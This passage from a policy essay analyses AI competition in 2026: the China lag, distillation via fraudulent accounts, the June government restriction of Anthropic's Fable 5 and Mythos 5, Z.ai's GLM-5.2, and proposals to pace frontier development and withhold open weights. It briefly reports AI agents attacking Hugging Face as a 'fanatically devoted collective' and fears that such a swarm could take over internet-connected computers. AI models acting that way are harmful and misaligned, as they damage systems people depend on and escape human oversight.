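Anthropic attributes most of the lag to computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic added that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had acknowledged that Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. That fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that computing power matters more than methods at the frontier, so publishing methods probably shortens the lag less than access to chips would.

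Distillation also shortens the lag. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. The numbers suggest a large effort but don't measure how many months it saved. Anthropic estimates that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. This is a forecast by a company that would benefit commercially from both measures. But if it is roughly right, a slowdown of the length Amodei wants would need a lead two to four times the present one.

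If no one released weights, Moonshot and Z.ai would still have their chips and engineers, and could still distil closed models. They could no longer build on one another's weights, and might lose some help from outside programmers. Nobody has measured how much that would slow them down. The available evidence suggests that a leader worried about being overtaken would still have rivals only months behind.

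Publication matters more to a leader that wants to give defenders time, because a rival that publishes its model can no longer control who uses it. Open release may therefore do little to speed up a second developer's progress to a dangerous level, while letting thousands of other people reach that level much sooner.

### Fable 5 and GLM-5.2

In June 2026 the American government restricted two leading closed models, and a strong open one appeared almost immediately. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without the safeguards that diverted risky security questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic couldn't practically check nationality across a shared service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Sivesind's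 *Alert* (2026) instead describes the order as a demand to disable both models for every user. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for about 100 vetted American organisations, but Fable 5 was still offline on 1 July.

Both accounts say Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, a day after the order, but CAISI dates the open-weight release to 16 June. Z.ai may have offered the model through its own service first, which would explain the difference. The company cited the restrictions as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%. The order can't have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes longer than a day. It could have affected the launch date, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

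Someone who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June probably couldn't download an equally capable model the next day, although some people saw the release of GLM-5.2 as proof that restricting American models was useless. According to Sivesind's headline, GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos" at finding bugs. The test behind this claim, by the security company Semgrep, covered one type of flaw and compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Claude Code 32–37%. CAISI's broader tests put GLM-5.2 well behind Mythos Preview, an earlier model than the two that the government restricted.

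The warning period was still short. In May, Amodei said defenders had perhaps six to 12 months before hacking ability like Mythos's became widely available. The weights of GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, were public within about four months of that warning. Sivesind thought such ability had become widely available in less than six weeks, but that was premature.

### Agreeing to slow down

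On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Its central request, which Willison quotes, is for American support for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That request doesn't cover open weights or what to do about a developer that refuses to slow down.

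Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. However, Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

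1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

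Amodei's list doesn't mention open weights. It would cover an open developer that counted as a frontier company, but perhaps not one that stayed four months behind the frontier. It includes Chinese developers only at the third step. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay and that Altman told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

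*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns the plan into principles for American law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he answers the objection about China by saying that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chips. Tighter chip controls could slow China's open developers without their consent, but wouldn't affect models they had already published.

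Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous one. The June order showed that a government can get a closed model withdrawn, but an open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so the test has to catch the danger before release. A threshold based on computing power might also miss a distilled model that became dangerous while staying below it.

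On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Her report mentions no separate rule for open weights. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a developer can't monitor a model that other people run on their own machines. If that test were applied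 strictly after release, it could rule out open models that would pass if they were closed.

A slowdown agreement could work with open models already in circulation, because few of the people who have copies can train a better model. A developer that stays outside the agreement and keeps training is a bigger threat. Leicht and Singer argue that if even one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before. An agreement that included Moonshot and Z.ai could therefore work even after millions of downloads of their old models. If it left them out, it would last about as long as their lag behind the frontier, whether or not they published their models. Published models would become a greater threat to a slowdown if they were good enough at AI research to help many smaller groups advance the frontier.

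### An excuse that every developer can use

When the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic objected that the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights made a similar argument in July about banning Chinese models. This argument can be true for each developer and still be misleading when every developer relies on it.

Suppose four companies will have equally dangerous models ready to publish in January, February, March and December. If only the first holds back, the public gets such a model a month later. If only the second or third holds back, the date doesn't change, because the January model is already out. Each of the first three can truthfully say that holding back alone would delay public access by a month at most, but if all three held back, the delay would be 11 months.

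A developer's excuse may also be weaker than it sounds, because the rival model may not be equal, as with GLM-5.2 and Mythos, or may exist because of the developer's own release. If Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, as the White House alleged, Anthropic couldn't cite Kimi K3 as evidence that a similar model would have appeared without Fable. An open developer has the same problem if its rivals start from its published weights.

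Companies could avoid this problem by each promising to withhold their weights only while the others do. Everyone can see when a developer publishes weights, so this promise is easier to check than a promise to train more slowly. Leicht and Singer say the methods for verifying slower training are still undeveloped. But one breach would end the agreement for models of that level. If the second company published in February, it couldn't take the weights back, and the first and third would have little reason to keep waiting.
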